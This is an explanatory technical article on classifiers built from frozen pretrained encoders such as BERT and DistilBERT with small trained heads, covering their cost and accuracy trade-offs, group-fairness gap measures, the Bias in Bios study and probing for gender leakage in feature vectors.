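# Frozen pretrained encoders with a small trained head, and what they can show about fairness

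## How a frozen encoder with a small head works, and why the design is common

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. It might label an online comment "toxic" or "not toxic", or assign one of 28 occupations to a short biography. A common way to build one starts with a pretrained encoder, a neural network that someone else has already trained on a large body of unlabelled text and that turns any text into vectors (lists of numbers). The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018. DistilBERT, which Hugging Face released a year later, is a smaller network that imitates it. Neither outputs labels such as occupations, so the developer attaches a small extra network, the head, which takes the encoder's vector for a text and computes one score per label.

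In full fine-tuning, training on the labelled examples changes the weights (the adjustable numbers) of both the encoder and the head. With a frozen encoder, training changes only the head's weights, and the encoder's stay as they were after pretraining. Older papers call this the feature-based approach or feature extraction, and when the head has one layer it is also called linear probing. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, lists the feature-based approach among the three most common ways to use a pretrained language model.

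Many experiments on group fairness use a frozen encoder. These experiments measure how a classifier's outputs and errors differ between groups of people, such as women and men. A difference could come from the encoder's vectors, the head, the labelled data, or the choice of encoder. Freezing the encoder holds its vectors constant while the researcher varies the rest.

### One sentence, step by step

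An encoder might be used to predict a person's occupation from the sentence "She teaches chemistry at a public school." A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, which keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into fragments. If all seven words in the sentence are in the vocabulary, each becomes one token. The tokenizer also adds a classification token at the start and a separator token at the end, for a total of nine.

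The encoder looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, adds information about the token's position, and passes the nine vectors through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention adds to every token's vector a weighted sum computed from the vectors of all nine tokens, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector for "school" differs from the one the same word would have in "a school of herring", because it now includes information from the neighbouring words. The last layer outputs a table of nine rows and 768 columns.

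The head takes one vector of fixed length, so a pooling rule reduces the table to a single row, the feature vector $z$. One rule keeps only the classification token's row, and another takes the mean of all rows. The choice matters more with a frozen encoder than with full fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues used the classification token's vector in their fine-tuned classifiers, but warned in a footnote that it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning. Pretraining had shaped it for a different task, judging whether one passage follows another. People still use it with frozen encoders. In Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), for example, the sample code for *fairlib*, an open-source library of fairness methods, takes BERT's features from the pooler, an extra dense layer that BERT applies to this vector.

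A linear head computes, for each occupation $k$, a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is a list of 768 weights and $b_k$ a single number. The softmax function turns the 28 scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest. A two-layer head first computes 768 intermediate numbers from $z$, sets the negative ones to zero, and computes the scores from those. That extra step lets it use combinations of features that a weighted sum cannot express.

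### What training can and cannot change

Write the whole classifier as $f(x) = h(E(x))$, with $E$ for the encoder together with its pooling rule and $h$ for the head. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, use nearly the same notation for a recent fairness method with a fixed BERT. Let $\theta$ stand for the head's weights. Training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the average loss over $n$ labelled texts,

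$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_\theta(E(x_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

by repeated small steps $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. No step touches $E$. The texts enter the formula only through $z_i = E(x_i)$, and these are constants. From the head's side, the training set is a spreadsheet with 768 columns and a column of labels.

If $E$ gives two texts the same vector, no head can put them in different classes. If the vectors hold the relevant distinction in a form that no weighted sum can pick out, a linear head will miss it, but a two-layer head may not. Training the head does not change $z$, so a separate classifier that can predict a person's gender from $z$ before training can do so equally well afterwards. The accuracy of that classifier is the leakage of the protected attribute (the group label used to measure fairness),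 and with a frozen encoder it depends only on the encoder, the pooling and the texts. Training changes only how much weight the head puts on the directions in $z$ that correlate with gender.

Published leakage figures need careful comparison because researchers measure leakage at different points in a model. Leteno and colleagues train their separate classifier on the finished model's internal vectors, which are downstream of $z$ and, unlike $z$, change during training. Leakage can be low in those vectors but high at the encoder's output.

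Freezing the weights in the usual software does not switch off dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero during training. A frozen encoder running in training mode will therefore give a slightly different vector for the same text each time. Computing all the vectors once, with dropout off, avoids this problem.

### DistilBERT

In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) cut BERT-base from 12 transformer layers to 6. They initialized the smaller model with every other layer of BERT and trained it to imitate the original, a procedure called distillation. Its vectors still have a length of 768, so a head of the same shape fits either encoder. They also removed the pooler and the token-type embeddings, which mark whether a token belongs to the first or second of two sentences.

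DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT-base but more than half the weights (66 million against 110 million), because it keeps nearly all of the table of token vectors at the bottom. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) count about 7 million weights in each BERT-base layer and 24 million in the embeddings.

On the development sets of GLUE, a group of nine English language-understanding tasks, DistilBERT averaged 77.0 and BERT-base 79.5, so DistilBERT kept about 97% of BERT-base's score, a figure that is often repeated. The gap varied by task and was 1.4 points on movie-review sentiment but 9.4 on RTE, a small textual-entailment task. Sanh and colleagues obtained all these scores with full fine-tuning, so the 97% figure does not show how good DistilBERT's vectors are when the encoder is frozen.

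One pass over a GLUE task on a CPU took BERT-base 668 seconds and DistilBERT 410. DistilBERT is called "60% faster" because it ran at 1.63 times the speed of BERT-base, which reduced the running time by 39%.

Because DistilBERT has no pooler, Hugging Face's ready-made classifier inserts a new, untrained 768-to-768 dense layer between the classification token's vector and the output layer. Anyone who freezes the encoder and trains "the last layers" is therefore training a two-layer head. DistilBERT's pretraining also left out the next-passage task, so it included no sentence-level task, and the doubt that Devlin and colleagues raised about the unadjusted classification vector applies to DistilBERT at least as strongly.

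### The arithmetic of freezing

For the occupation task, a linear head from 768 features to 28 occupations has $768 \times 28 + 28 = 21{,}532$ weights to train. A two-layer head with 768 intermediate numbers has $768 \times 768 + 768 = 590{,}592$ in its first layer and the same 21,532 in its second. The total, 612,124, is under 1% of the number in DistilBERT.

During training, Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for each trainable weight, in addition to the weight and its gradient. At four bytes per number, that takes 16 bytes per trainable weight, or about 1.06 GB for all of DistilBERT and 10 MB for the two-layer head. Training all of DistilBERT also requires memory for the intermediate results used in the backward pass, which usually take up more than the 1.06 GB.

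Freezing the encoder saves the most computation when many experiments use the same texts. The training part of the biography dataset has 257,000 texts. At 768 numbers of four bytes each, their feature vectors take up about 0.79 GB, and the encoder has to compute them only once. Without pooling, at 100 tokens per biography, they would take up 79 GB. Suppose a researcher wants to compare eight fairness methods with five random seeds each, and each run goes through the data three times. Full fine-tuning would require nearly 31 million forward passes through the encoder, one biography at a time, and as many backward passes. With stored vectors, the encoder needs only 257,000 forward passes and no backward passes. Devlin and colleagues described this advantage in 2018, noting that a representation that takes a lot of computation can be computed once and then used in many experiments that take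 little.

Freezing the encoder saves much less time if its vectors are not stored. *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations for Text Classification* (Büyüköz, 2020) reports that training and testing on film reviews took 228 seconds with DistilBERT frozen and 246 seconds with it fine-tuned. This small difference is consistent with running the encoder again on every pass.

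Besides saving computation, freezing the encoder can reduce overfitting and make results easier to reproduce. Fine-tuning 66 million weights on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled texts leaves a lot of room for overfitting, and results can vary widely with the random seed. Devlin and colleagues found fine-tuning of their larger model unstable on some small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the best run. A linear head trained with the usual loss and a little regularisation has a single best solution, so two laboratories with the same stored vectors should arrive at the same classifier. This is useful for comparing fairness methods because the inputs are identical, so a difference in the results has to come from the method, the head or the handling of the data.

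Leteno and colleagues give similar practical reasons for not fine-tuning BERT. Fine-tuning makes training more complex and may hinder convergence, and leaving the encoder frozen lets their method work with any encoder of any size. They also tried the method with SFR-Embedding-2_R, an embedding model built on the 7-billion-weight Mistral, on which a plain head reached 85.5% accuracy over the 28 occupations. The design began with small encoders, but the case for it is stronger with larger ones. By the calculation above, fine-tuning SFR-Embedding-2_R with Adam would take about 112 GB of memory, not counting intermediate results.

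### What freezing costs in accuracy

In published results, freezing the encoder lowers accuracy by between 0 and 28 points. Much of that variation comes from the choice of head.

The BERT paper includes an early and favourable test of a frozen encoder. Devlin and colleagues used vectors from a frozen BERT-base to tag the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The best frozen version reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.1 on the development data, against 96.4 with full fine-tuning. This version joined the vectors of the top four layers and fed them, token by token, to a two-layer recurrent network with millions of weights of its own. With the last layer's vectors alone, the same network scored 94.9. The result is therefore not quite evidence that training the output layer alone is nearly as good as training everything, though later writers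 have sometimes taken it that way.

The same caution applies to *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019), which compared the two approaches on seven datasets. With BERT-base, it found almost no difference in sentiment classification or in MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but a large difference in detecting paraphrases. The frozen models used a learned mixture of all the layers and elaborate task-specific networks with access to every token, and one of the paper's guidelines is to add many task parameters when the encoder is frozen. The result shows that a frozen BERT's token vectors hold most of what these tasks need, but not how much of it survives pooling or how much a small head can then extract.

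Lee and colleagues tested something much closer to the small-head design. They trained only BERT-base's output layers, about 0.6 million weights, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 56.4%, where guessing would score about a third. Averaged over tasks, the models kept 64% of their original quality. These figures probably understate somewhat how well the design can perform. The frozen runs reused the very small learning rates that had worked best for full fine-tuning, and an untrained head may not learn enough at those rates in three passes over the data.

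For DistilBERT there is a direct comparison by Raschka, in *Finetuning Large Language Models*, on 20,000 training reviews from the film site IMDb. Logistic regression on the frozen classification-token vectors reached 83% accuracy on the test set. Training the two output layers of the ready-made classifier, with the same encoder still frozen, reached 87%, and training everything reached 92%. The step from 83 to 87 is as instructive as the step from 87 to 92, since the encoder was the same in both of the lower results and only the head and its training differed. (Raschka puts the last two layers of such a model at 60,000 weights. For two classes they have 592,130, so a zero seems to have gone missing.)

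| Study | Encoder and head | Task | Encoder frozen | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | BERT-base, all layers, large head | Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Peters and colleagues | BERT-base, all layers, large head | Inference (MNLI) | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Peters and colleagues | BERT-base, all layers, large head | Paraphrase (MRPC) | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | BERT-base, output layers only | Sentiment (SST-2) | 84.9 | 92.7 |
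| Lee and colleagues | BERT-base, output layers only | Inference (MNLI) | 56.4 | 84.2 |
| Raschka | DistilBERT, logistic regression | Sentiment (IMDb) | 83 | 92 |
| Raschka | DistilBERT, two-layer head | Sentiment (IMDb) | 87 | 92 |
| Büyüköz | DistilBERT, two-layer head | Protest news (F-score) | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| Büyüköz | DistilBERT, two-layer head | Film reviews (F-score) | 79 | 79 |

The fairness experiments mostly classify single texts, so the sentiment rows are the better guide to them. Excluding Büyüköz's, those rows show a loss of roughly five to nine points from using a small head. MNLI, where scores drop sharply, tests the relation between two sentences, which a single pooled vector from an unadjusted encoder seems to capture badly.

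Büyüköz's results are the exception, and they deserve weight because the frozen and fine-tuned models used the same kind of head. However, the datasets were small (7,974 training sentences for the film reviews), and only one of the three learning rates tried is in the range normally used for fine-tuning BERT. The results may therefore understate how well fine-tuning can do. Still, freezing did not hurt performance on small datasets with little tuning, and a lot of applied work is done under those conditions.

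The design can also perform badly. *BERT Goes to Law School* (2019) reports that a frozen BERT with a trained head did worse on contract clauses than a simple network using word counts. Contracts differ greatly from the books and Wikipedia articles BERT was pretrained on, and a frozen encoder can't adapt to the difference.

*Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models* (2021) reports that a frozen BERT's performance depends heavily on which layer the head is attached to, and that the second layer was best for one sentiment task. Peters and colleagues trained simple classifiers on averaged vectors from each layer and found that sentiment accuracy instead rose towards the top layers. I know of no rule for choosing the best layer in advance, and most experiments use the last one.

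Developers can also freeze only some of the encoder's layers. When Lee and colleagues trained the top three of BERT-base's twelve layers along with the head, accuracy recovered to 90.8% on SST-2 and 82.0% on MNLI. Raschka found that training only DistilBERT's output layers and last two transformer layers worked about as well as training the whole model.

### When fine-tuning damages the features

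All of these comparisons, apart from some of Büyüköz's tests, evaluate the classifier on texts like those it was trained on. Freezing can do better than fine-tuning when the test data differ from the training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) found this for images, using ten pairs of datasets in which the test images differ from the training images, for instance sketches in place of photographs. On held-out images similar to the training images, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and a linear head on frozen features averaged 83%. On the images that differed, fine-tuning averaged 59% and the linear head 66%.

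Their explanation works in a simplified model where the encoder is a matrix $B$ and the head a vector $v$, so that the prediction is $v^\top B x$. Stack the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and the targets in $Y$. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X .$$

For any direction $u$ orthogonal to all the training inputs, $Xu = 0$, and so $\nabla_B L\, u = 0$. Fine-tuning therefore changes how the encoder treats inputs that resemble the training data without changing how it treats other inputs, while the head adapts to the changed part.

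A small invented example shows the damage. Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the pretrained encoder computes $x_1 + x_2$, which is right up to a factor of two. In the training data, $x_2$ is always zero. With the encoder frozen, the head learns the factor 2, and the model is correct everywhere. If both are instead fine-tuned, with the head starting at zero, training changes the head and the encoder's first weight together until their product is 2, with the head at about 1.25 and the weight at about 1.60. The encoder's second weight stays at 1 because $x_2$ is always zero. The model still fits the training data perfectly, but it multiplies $x_2$ by 1.25 instead of 2.

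The example also suggests training the head first, with the encoder frozen. The head then reaches 2 and no error remains, so later fine-tuning does not distort the encoder. Kumar and colleagues tested this two-step recipe on their ten pairs and found it one point better than plain fine-tuning on familiar images and ten points better on unfamiliar ones.

Their argument requires that the pretrained features already be good and that the shift be large. With weaker features, or with test images very close to the training images, fine-tuning did better on both counts. The experiments are on images, and the proof concerns a two-layer linear network. Büyüköz's tests on unfamiliar text showed smaller differences. Classifiers trained on Indian news and tested on Chinese news scored 76.8 frozen and 76.4 fine-tuned, while those trained on film reviews and tested on product reviews scored 66.8 frozen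 and 68 fine-tuned. For text classifiers of this size, the idea that freezing protects the features is a reasonable hypothesis with mixed support.

### Three ways to measure a gap

Let $Y$ be the true label, $\hat Y$ the prediction and $A$ the protected attribute, with two groups $a$ and $b$. The demographic parity gap compares how often the classifier gives each group the positive label, right or wrong:

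$$\Delta_{DP} = \big|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=b)\big| .$$

The TPR gap looks only at true members of the class and compares the share that the classifier recognises, the true positive rate:

$$\Delta_{TPR} = \big|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=1, A=a) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=1, A=b)\big| .$$

The false positive rate gap, $\Delta_{FPR}$, is the same difference among texts that are not in the class ($Y=0$). The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two, $\Delta_{EO} = \max(\Delta_{TPR}, \Delta_{FPR})$.

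Here is an invented toxicity classifier on 1,000 comments from each of two groups:

| | Group a | Group b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic comments | 400 | 200 | |
| Toxic comments flagged | 320 | 150 | |
| Harmless comments flagged | 60 | 200 | |
| Rate of positive predictions | 380/1,000 = 0.38 | 350/1,000 = 0.35 | 0.03 |
| True positive rate | 320/400 = 0.80 | 150/200 = 0.75 | 0.05 |
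| False positive rate | 60/600 = 0.10 | 200/800 = 0.25 | 0.15 |

The classifier is nearly fair by demographic parity, with a gap of 0.03, but its equalized odds gap is 0.15, and it flags harmless comments from group b two and a half times as often as those from the other group. The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. A perfect classifier on these data would flag 40% of one group and 20% of the other, so its demographic parity gap would be 0.20 and its equalized odds gap would be zero. The appropriate measure depends on whether one accepts the difference in the true labels as given, which is not a statistical question.

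Gaps measured on small groups are noisy. With 400 truly toxic comments in one group and 200 in the other, the standard error of the difference in true positive rates is about 0.037, so the gap of 0.05 could well be due to chance. The false positive gap of 0.15 is more than seven standard errors from zero.

With 28 occupations there are 28 TPR gaps, and papers usually combine them as a root mean square,

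$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{28}\textstyle\sum_{c} \Delta_{TPR,c}^2}\, ,$$

which gives large gaps extra weight: gaps of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20 have a mean of 0.08 and a root mean square of 0.117. Leteno and colleagues report this figure upside down, as a fairness score of 100 times one minus the gap, so that 85 means a gap of 0.15. They also define demographic parity as the distance between one group's rate and the overall rate, which for two groups of equal size is half the distance between the groups. Some authors average the true and false positive gaps where others take the larger, and in the table that would turn 0.15 into 0.10. Shen and colleagues wrote *fairlib* partly because such details vary so much from paper to paper, and it is unsafe to compare gaps across papers without checking them.

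### What the group labels mean

The formulas treat $A$ as given. In the datasets that recur in this field, it stands for quite different things.

Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019, consists of short online biographies in English, each labeled with one of 28 occupations. The version in common use has 257,000 biographies for training, 40,000 for validation and 99,000 for testing. The gender label is binary and comes from the pronouns in the text, so a biography that says "she" counts as a woman's. Nobody asked the people described what their gender was, and people who go by other pronouns do not appear as a group. The label is sensible for studying how a classifier responds to gendered text, but the pronouns it comes from remain in the classifier's input unless the researcher deletes them.

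Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, released Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites with toxicity ratings from crowdworkers. For part of the collection, raters also marked which identities a comment mentions, such as women, Muslims or Black people. These labels describe what a comment is about, so a comment in the "Muslim" group may come from a Muslim, from someone defending Muslims or from someone attacking them. A high false positive rate for that group means the classifier tends to flag harmless comments about Muslims. We cannot tell from the data how it treats comments written by Muslims.

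The Moji dataset, called DIAL in some papers, goes back to work by Blodgett and colleagues in 2016. The task is to predict whether a tweet is positive or negative, and the label comes from an emoji removed from the text. The usual version has 100,000 tweets for training and 8,000 each for validation and testing. A statistical model of dialect sorts the tweets into two groups, those that resemble African American English and those that resemble Standard American English. Papers often call this attribute race or ethnicity, but it records how a tweet is written, and many Black Americans tweet in Standard American English.

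Leteno and colleagues had no access to Moji's raw tweets, and they note that the available vectors come from DeepMoji, an encoder pretrained to predict emoji. An experiment on those vectors tests a head on an encoder whose pretraining closely resembled the task, so its results may not carry over to BERT or DistilBERT.

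## Predicting occupations from biographies: gender in the features and in the errors

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether classifiers that infer people's occupations from their biographies make different mistakes about women and men. They did, even though none of them contained a pretrained transformer. This makes the study a useful reference point for later work on BERT and its relatives, where any gap could too easily be blamed on the encoder.

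### The biographies and the three classifiers

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with two capitalised words followed by "is a" and a job title from the US government's list of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent titles and merged a few, such as economics professors with other professors. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 biographies from sixteen crawls between 2014 and 2018. The classes are very uneven in size, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers. The opening sentence supplies the label, and the classifier receives only the rest. For example, it must predict "nurse" from later sentences about a degree, patient support and weight-loss surgery.

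The simplest of the three classifiers predicted occupation with a logistic regression on a bag of words, a vector with one entry per vocabulary word that is 1 if the word occurs in the biography and 0 otherwise. The second used a logistic regression on the average of the biography's pretrained fastText word vectors. This is already a frozen encoder with a linear head, though a crude one, because each word has the same vector regardless of the words around it. The third was a recurrent network that started from the same word vectors, processed the text in both directions and learned how much weight to give each word.

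For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues subtracted the men's true positive rate (TPR) from the women's and compared this gap with the share of women in the occupation. The classifiers tended to have a lower TPR for whichever gender was in the minority.

| Classifier | Pretrained part | Correlation of gap with women's share | Same, gender words removed | Predictions changed by swapping gender words |
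|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | None | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged word vectors | Word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | Word vectors | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The last column comes from a separate test that deleted first names from the test biographies, swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", and left the rest unchanged. This changed more than twice as many predictions with averaged word vectors as with the bag of words, so the choice of features affects how strongly a classifier responds to a pronoun. The bag-of-words classifier recognised some female rappers only after the swap, and it had previously labelled 14.7% of them as models.

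It barely affects the correlations, though. The bag of words has no pretrained part, yet its gaps follow the share of women as closely as those of the other two. A similar correlation on frozen BERT or DistilBERT features therefore does not by itself show that the encoder is the cause.

### What remains after the gender words are gone

As a remedy, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted words that reveal gender, a step they call scrubbing. They removed the person's first name and eleven words, including "she", "his" and "mrs". Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but the correlations fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

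They next checked how much gender information was left in the scrubbed text. From each of the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender, they drew 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men, so that a classifier couldn't score well by guessing "woman" for every nurse. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A bag-of-words classifier predicted gender correctly for 65.5% of the biographies and a recurrent network for 68.2%.

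The recurrent network's attention weights showed that it relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" to predict gender. The occupation classifier trained on scrubbed text gave "women" more weight than the one trained on full text, which suggests that it used the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns. But it put weight on "women" for occupations with little or no gap too, so using gender information does not always produce a gap.

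De-Arteaga and colleagues report in their appendix that the network trained on scrubbed text gave "she" more attention in an unscrubbed test biography than the network trained on text with pronouns did. They attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which let a classifier respond to words that were absent from its training data. The same effect may occur with frozen encoders if someone scrubs the training texts but leaves the pronouns in the texts the classifier later processes.

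The remaining differences could arise because men and women describe the same work differently, or because they specialise in different parts of an occupation. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

### How a gap compounds an imbalance

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 surgeons are women, and that a classifier recognises 80% of the men and 60% of the women as surgeons. It recognises 640 men and 120 women, so women are 20% of the surgeons but $120/760 = 15.8\%$ of those recognised.

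In general, if $\pi$ is the women's share before and $\pi'$ their share among those recognised,

$$\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{TPR_{women}}{TPR_{men}} .$$

In the example, the ratio of women to men starts at 0.25, and the classifier multiplies it by 0.75. This factor is the ratio of the two groups' rates, so it can vary even when the difference between the rates is the same. Rates of 0.9 and 0.7 are also 20 points apart, but they multiply the ratio by 0.78. The smaller group's share falls further whenever it has the lower rate, which is the usual case given the positive correlations in the table. Among real surgeons in the test data, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women, so the women's share fell from 14.6% of all surgeons to 11.6% of those recognised.

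The effect accumulates if the people recognised in one round become the candidates for the next. If the example's rates stayed fixed, the women's share would be 12.3% after a second round and 9.5% after a third. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds for the recurrent network, with the gap depending on the women's share at each step and widening as that share fell.

These calculations cover only surgeons whom the classifier labels correctly, but a recruiter searching for surgeons would also get some people in other occupations. The simulation also assumes that the next candidates come only from people one classifier recognised, which is not true of any labour market. It is good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

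### Measuring leakage with a probe

The gender classifiers in the scrubbing test are probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's vectors. The leakage is a gender probe's accuracy on new biographies. This accuracy means little without a comparison, because a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what pretraining put into the vectors.

One such reason is memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied it with probes that predict a word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT. For a control task, they gave every word a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and control accuracy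 the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5.

The two accuracies on the real task are almost the same, but the second probe could have reached its score largely by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy, while dropout, the usual remedy, did not help. Hewitt and Liang also tried an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe on its output reached 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the probe on the trained layer could rely less on recognising individual words. Judged by accuracy alone, training would seem to have added no information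 about parts of speech to that layer.

Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows a weakness in it. The paper's probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other tests in the paper had suggested that the probe itself learned very little. Control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe, because random tags are easy to learn from vectors that preserve each word's identity.

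A more basic difficulty with gender in biographies is that control tasks suit properties of words, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A word recurs thousands of times but a biography occurs only once, so a probe trained on randomly labelled biographies learns nothing it can use on the test set. *Refit the Probe* (2026) illustrates this with artificial sequences. When labels were shuffled across whole sequences, the control probes scored 50% on a two-way task, which is chance, while the real probes were almost perfect. Such a control can catch a faulty experiment, but it can't detect a probe that infers gender from occupation.

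A better control for biographies can be adapted from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). To check whether a probe was exploiting a vector's position in a chain of reasoning, the researchers shuffled the real labels only among vectors at the same position. For biographies, the equivalent is to shuffle the gender labels within each occupation. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that most nurses are women, so any additional accuracy from a probe trained on the real labels would come from gender information other than the occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues controlled for occupation by balancing their sample instead.

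It is also useful to compare a pretrained encoder with one that has random weights. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) does this on Bias in Bios with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer. Instead of accuracy, the paper uses description length, a measure from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). This is the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels to someone who already has the vectors, and it is lower when a probe learns quickly from them. The paper reports the result as a compression rate, where 1 means that the vectors save no bits.

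Pretrained RoBERTa had a rate of 10.1, and RoBERTa with random weights had a rate of 5.6. Even the untrained network's output contains a good deal of information about gender, because the pronouns in the input affect it. After full fine-tuning on the occupation task, RoBERTa's rate was 4.1, lower than the untrained network's.

### Why leakage does not prove use

Suppose a linear head has to choose between surgeon and nurse. It compares two scores, so its decision depends on the difference of their weight vectors, $d = w_{surgeon} - w_{nurse}$. Let $\mu_w$ and $\mu_m$ be the average feature vectors of female and male surgeons. Gender then shifts the average score by

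$$d \cdot (\mu_w - \mu_m).$$

The gap in true positive rate (TPR) between women and men can be zero even if a probe predicts gender perfectly. In an invented example with two features, the first measures how much a biography is about performing surgery, and the second is $+1$ for women and $-1$ for men. A probe that uses the second feature is always right. A head with $d = (1, 0)$ ignores that feature, so its TPR gap is zero if the first feature has the same distribution among female and male surgeons. With $d = (1, -0.5)$, the same features produce a gap.

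Leakage within occupations is necessary but not sufficient for a TPR gap. If the vectors of women and men in an occupation have the same distribution, every head has the same TPR for both. De-Arteaga and colleagues give this argument for scrubbed text, and it also applies to feature vectors.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's vectors and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could predict a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected those predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties their task does not require. According to Belinkov, every training example had the same value of the property, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still predict it after training.

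A probe may also detect more than the intended concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes put weight on features that merely correlate with the concept, even in a set-up designed to favour the concept itself. A gender probe may therefore partly detect occupation, or whether a biography mentions children.

Orgad and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa many times on differently prepared biographies, so they could compare leakage with gaps directly. Across these models, the compression rate, which measures leakage, explained about 5% of the variance in the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation. When they froze each encoder and trained a new linear head on the original, unbalanced biographies, the compression rate explained 30%. For the encoders fine-tuned on balanced data, the correlation rose from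 0.32 with the old head to 0.70 with the new one. Leakage seems to be a better guide to how a new head might behave when trained on skewed data than to how the current head behaves.

### Does one linear direction suffice?

A linear probe detects gender only along a single direction in the feature space, so it would understate the leakage if encoders stored such attributes nonlinearly. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested this on eight datasets in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (ESANN, April 2026). They trained two classifiers, a linear layer and a network with one hidden layer, to predict group labels from frozen, mean-pooled vectors. The encoders came from eleven families, including BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, Llama and OpenAI's embedding models, and had up to 7 billion weights.

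Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and equals the group's share of the data for a random one, so low values partly reflect rare groups. These are the linear layer's scores on seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | What the group label records | BERT | DistilBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Pronouns in a biography | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
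| WinoQueer | Group in a stereotyping sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StereoSet | Group in a stereotyping sentence | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Group in a stereotyping sentence | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Jigsaw | Identity that a comment mentions | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SBIC | Group that a post attacks | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| ImplicitHate | Group that a post attacks | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

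On Bias in Bios, one direction is enough to predict the gender label, and adding a hidden layer did not help for any encoder. This is the easiest case in the table because the label records the pronouns in the biography. Over all datasets, the linear layer was better by a tiny but statistically significant margin (0.08 standard deviations).

Classifiers with a hidden layer did better than those without one on Jigsaw and on TwitterAAE, a set of tweets labelled by dialect. The TwitterAAE result is less reliable than the Jigsaw result because training failed to converge for many encoders, and OpenAI's embeddings did no better than chance. Schröder and colleagues also took encoders that had seemed to benefit from a hidden layer, trained both kinds of classifier on one dataset and tested them on the others. The hidden layer's advantage carried over after training on Jigsaw, which is evidence against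 overfitting, but after training on SBIC the hidden layer usually made results worse. Jigsaw has ten to twenty times as many training examples as SBIC or ImplicitHate, so the extra layer may need more data.

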